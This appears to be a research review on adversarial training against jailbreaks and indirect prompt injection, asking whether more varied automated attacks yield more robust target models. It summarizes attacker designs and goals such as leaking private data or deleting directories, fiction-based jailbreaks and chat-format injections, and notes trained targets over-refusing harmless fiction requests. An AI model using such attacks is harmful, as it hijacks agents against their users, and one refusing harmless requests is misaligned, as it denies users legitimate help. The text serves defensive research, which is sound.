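Developers collect attacks mainly to repair the target, usually by training it on the attacks that worked. Tava gives the usual argument for variety, that a target has a narrower range of failures to learn from when the attacker repeats itself. Researchers can test this by training a target on one set of attacks and then trying different ones on it. In Yun and colleagues' cross-attack test, roughly a quarter to a third of Active Attacks' prompts got past a target trained on a less varied attacker's prompts. Other studies have trained targets in similar ways, but they nearly always changed something else along with variety.

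### AdvGRPO's targets

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker and a Qwen2.5-7B target in alternation, switching every ten steps. Half of the target's training requests were harmless, so that it wouldn't learn to refuse everything. They compared their trained target with those from Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, a system from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025).

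The first four columns give the percentage of prompts that drew harmful content. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a collection of jailbreaks that people wrote and shared. The last column gives the percentage of XSTest's harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the target answered.

| Target | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.8 | 23.7 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 95.6 |
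| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 22.0 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 1.2 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 2.0 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 1.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 93.6 |

With the larger attacker, AdvGRPO's target did as well as AdvGame's on HarmBench and nearly as well on WildGuardTest. On WildJailbreak and DAN, attacks succeeded against AdvGRPO's target more than twice as often as against AdvGame's. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their attacker's narrow range, mostly thrillers and crime novels, may explain the weak DAN result.

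The link between attack variety and target safety is a conjecture, because Bullwinkel and colleagues never trained a second target on more varied attacks while keeping everything else the same. AdvGame differs from AdvGRPO in many ways besides variety. AdvGame's judge picks the better of two attacks instead of scoring each one, and its attacker and target are updated together. It also trains the target to answer harmful requests with safe, related information, while the attacker tries to get harmless requests refused. The paper doesn't report how varied AdvGame's attacks were, so the gap between the two methods' results can't be attributed to variety. AdvGRPO's harmful requests all came from AdvBench, which contains many near-duplicates, so its attack goals were narrow too.

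The table contains some evidence against a simple link between variety and safety. Self-RedTeam's self-play attacker used several tactics, yet its target did worse than AdvGRPO's on all four attack sets. Attack success against AdvGRPO's best target was three-quarters lower than against the untrained target on both WildJailbreak and HarmBench. The only exception was DAN, where it was 39 percent lower.

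Part of AdvGame's advantage may come from caution, since its target refused about one in five of the harmless XSTest requests. But it answered more of WildJailbreak's harmless requests than AdvGRPO's best target did (94.4 versus 88.8 percent), so caution can't explain the whole advantage.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran an ablation with three runs per version, but it varied other parts of the training. For example, starting with an untrained attacker raised DAN's success rate from 22.9 to 29.4 percent. The full version's results varied by about six points between runs, so the 14-point gap to AdvGame on DAN is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Chance could easily explain the difference of less than two points between the 7B and 14B attackers.

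### The same training with different attacks

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a controlled test. The researchers trained an attacker with GRPO, without example jailbreaks. Its reward was the product of two scores, one for getting past the target's refusal and one for keeping the original intent. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 800 plain harmful requests and about 800 rewrites that had worked.

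This target's average harm score fell by 43.2 percent when tested with five attack methods it had not trained on. The score depends on how specific and convincing a harmful reply is. An otherwise identical target trained on a fixed family of attacks did not generalize as well.

Markasserithodi and colleagues conclude that the variety of training attacks caused the difference. But swapping the attacks also changed their source. One set came from an attacker trained against the target itself, so its attacks may have been better training data for reasons unrelated to variety. The attacker's reward also didn't favor variety, and Tava's attackers became less varied when rewarded only for success.

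These attacks seem to have been fairly narrow. The trained target refused more harmless requests than before, mainly ones involving fiction or role play. It may have learned to distrust fiction because the attacker used so much of it. Its score on a general conversation test also fell, from 7.42 to 5.50. Handwritten role-play jailbreaks still succeeded 27.8 percent of the time, although plain harmful requests and two sets of replayed attacks never did. AdvGRPO's target was also vulnerable to jailbreaks written by people.

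### When the larger collection gave the weaker defense

On November 20, 2026, Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that in three of four tests, agents trained on a larger collection of prompt injections were easier to hijack than agents trained on a smaller one. An agent here is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email.

In the experiment, He and colleagues ran two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks involving indirect prompt injection. RL-Hammer comes from *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), which drops the KL penalty so that the attacker can specialize.

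He and colleagues saved every attack that worked at any point in training. They then trained copies of the target on each collection in two ways. One method trained the target to imitate what it had done when there was no planted text. The other used reinforcement learning and rewarded the target only when it finished the user's task without following the planted text.

They tested the targets on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three attack methods that the targets had not trained on. One method used fixed texts that imitate the chat format. The other two rewrote an attack up to about 250 times, and one of these stored its attempts in a MAP-Elites grid. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful method hijacked. The last column is for PIPETTE-Red, a new attacker they built to find more varied attacks.

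| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks collected against Qwen3-4B | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Hijacked after imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Attacks collected against Llama-3.1-8B | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Hijacked after imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defense in three of the four comparisons, but only one of those gaps is large. The other two are differences of one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. The 40 tasks were also unusually vulnerable, because the team chose ones where simple attacks had already worked on the untrained Qwen3-4B.

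### How He and colleagues looked for repeats

They first had a small language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, without mentioning the particular task. For example, an attack might pretend that the user's task was already finished. They turned these explanations into embeddings and looked for 32 shared components, which they call strategy primitives, by solving

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|X - D\Gamma\|_F^2 + \alpha\|\Gamma\|_1$$

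Each column of $X$ is the embedding of one explanation, each column of $D$ is a component, and $\Gamma$ holds the weights that combine the components. The first term makes the combinations match the explanations, and the second keeps most weights at zero, so each explanation uses only a few components.

The team then gave a larger language model a new attack and the five components that matched it best, and the model rated how completely those components explained the attack. They rescaled the rating to between 0 and 1. A rewording of an old attack should score near 1 and a new strategy near 0.

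To see whether the collections were still gaining new strategies, the researchers rebuilt the components after every 25 training steps and used them to explain the unseen chat-format attacks. RL-Hammer's score leveled off near 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score stopped rising after the first two rounds and sometimes fell. PIPETTE-Red's score reached about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B.

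This is indirect evidence of repetition, because the team measured how well a collection explained one family of outside attacks and didn't count repeats within the collection. PISmith's falling score also shows a limit of the measure, because a growing collection can't lose a strategy and the fall must have another cause. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies crowd out rare ones when the components are built. They also acknowledge that nobody has checked the ratings against human judgment.

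### What the more varied collection changed

PIPETTE-Red adds a reward equal to an attack's success multiplied by one minus its explanation score, so a successful attack that scores 0.9 adds 0.1 and one that scores 0.2 adds 0.8. The targets trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks had the fewest hijacked tasks in all four comparisons.

The most informative comparison is with PISmith on Qwen3-4B, because the two attackers broke almost the same number of practice tasks (395 and 385 out of 560) and collected fairly similar numbers of attacks. After reinforcement learning, the target trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks lost 8 tasks and the one trained on PISmith's lost 19. After imitation, they lost 1 and 5 respectively. The number of successful attacks therefore probably can't explain the gap.

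Sampling might partly explain the weaker defenses. PIPETTE-Red used 12 tasks per step with six attacks on each, while PISmith used four tasks with 16 attacks on each, so PIPETTE-Red's examples may have been spread more evenly over the tasks. He and colleagues don't claim that poor coverage of strategies was the only reason.

The training method mattered at least as much as the attacks. After training on PISmith's collection, Qwen3-4B was hijacked on 19 tasks with reinforcement learning but only 5 with imitation. However, imitation can make a target less useful, and a target that gives up on a task can't be hijacked. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2 percent of ordinary tasks before training and 16.5 percent after imitation on PISmith's collection. After imitation on PIPETTE-Red's collection, it completed 29.9 percent and was hijacked on fewer tasks, so the better defense didn't come from giving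 up more often.

### What OpenAI reports about GPT-Red

GPT-Red, the attacker that OpenAI announced in July 2026, focuses on prompt injection. According to Wallace and colleagues, each training attempt begins with the system sampling an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of several targets. The system then chooses a place where the attacker may insert text, usually the result of a tool call, and a goal that suits the place, such as leaking private data or deleting a directory.

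The environments mostly come from ordinary tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models, including web browsing, email and coding. An attack that breaks the rules of the environment receives no reward.

An assigned goal works partly like a seed, because the attacker can't switch to an easier goal. But Wallace and colleagues don't describe their method as seeding or say how OpenAI wrote the goals. They report that a few examples or general guidance on strategy can steer the trained attacker, but describe no reward for staying close to an example. GPT-Red is therefore evidence about varied environments and targets, not about anchoring an attack to a fixed text.

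OpenAI relies mainly on its many targets to keep the attacks varied. The evidence that this works is weaker than the evidence that the targets became more robust.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| With a single target, attackers often collapse | Preliminary experiments, without figures |
| With many targets, the attacker tailors its attacks | Attacks found against one of nine frozen targets did not always work on the other eight |
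| Attacks vary even within one environment | Researchers read the attacks |
| More robust targets force more varied attacks | Inference from the training method |
| Training the attacker makes the target more robust | Better results on held-out direct injections than with untrained attackers |

In the transfer test, an attack may also fail on a second target because that target is harder to attack in general, even if the attacker uses one tactic throughout. Counting the tactics used against each target would have been a more direct test.

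The robustness results are mostly strong. In one test, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. OpenAI also held out whole datasets and all of agentic coding. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50 percent of attacks, and 89 percent in the best case. It also resisted every human-written attack from a 2025 public competition, though the judge wrongly counted one as a success. Against attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning, robustness rose from 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 95.9 percent for GPT-5.6.

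The announcement *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (OpenAI, 2026) also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection test, it failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. These attacks resemble the ones GPT-5.6 Sol was trained on, so the human-written attacks and held-out areas are better evidence that the repair generalizes.

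None of these results isolates the effect of variety. GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in much more than its red-teaming data, and the trained attackers were stronger than the untrained ones, not just possibly more varied. OpenAI did not report a comparison with a copy of GPT-5.6 trained on equally strong but repetitive attacks.

### Goals or tactics?

For prompt injection, current evidence favors varying the tactics over reaching more tasks. RL-Hammer broke 187 of the 560 practice tasks on Qwen3-4B and PISmith broke 385, but targets trained on PISmith's attacks were no safer overall than those trained on RL-Hammer's. PIPETTE-Red broke about as many tasks as PISmith with what appear to be more varied strategies, and targets trained on its attacks were safer. This fits the nature of prompt injection, since the target should ignore a planted instruction whatever the task.

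Goals may matter more for jailbreaks, because the target also has to recognize that a request is harmful. This may partly explain why targets trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks, which were apparently mostly about privacy, still complied with many of Active Attacks' prompts. AdvGRPO's results suggest that tactics matter more. All the harmful requests in its target's training came from AdvBench, but the target still improved greatly on HarmBench and WildGuardTest, and much less on DAN's unfamiliar role-play prompts. However, HarmBench partly follows AdvBench, so its goals weren't entirely new.

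To compare varied goals with varied tactics directly, researchers would train two copies of one target on equal numbers of successful attacks. They would train one copy on many goals with a single tactic and the other on a single goal with many tactics, then test both on new goals and new tactics separately. They would also have to match the strength of the attacks, because AdvGRPO's ablation suggests that a stronger attacker alone can make the target safer.
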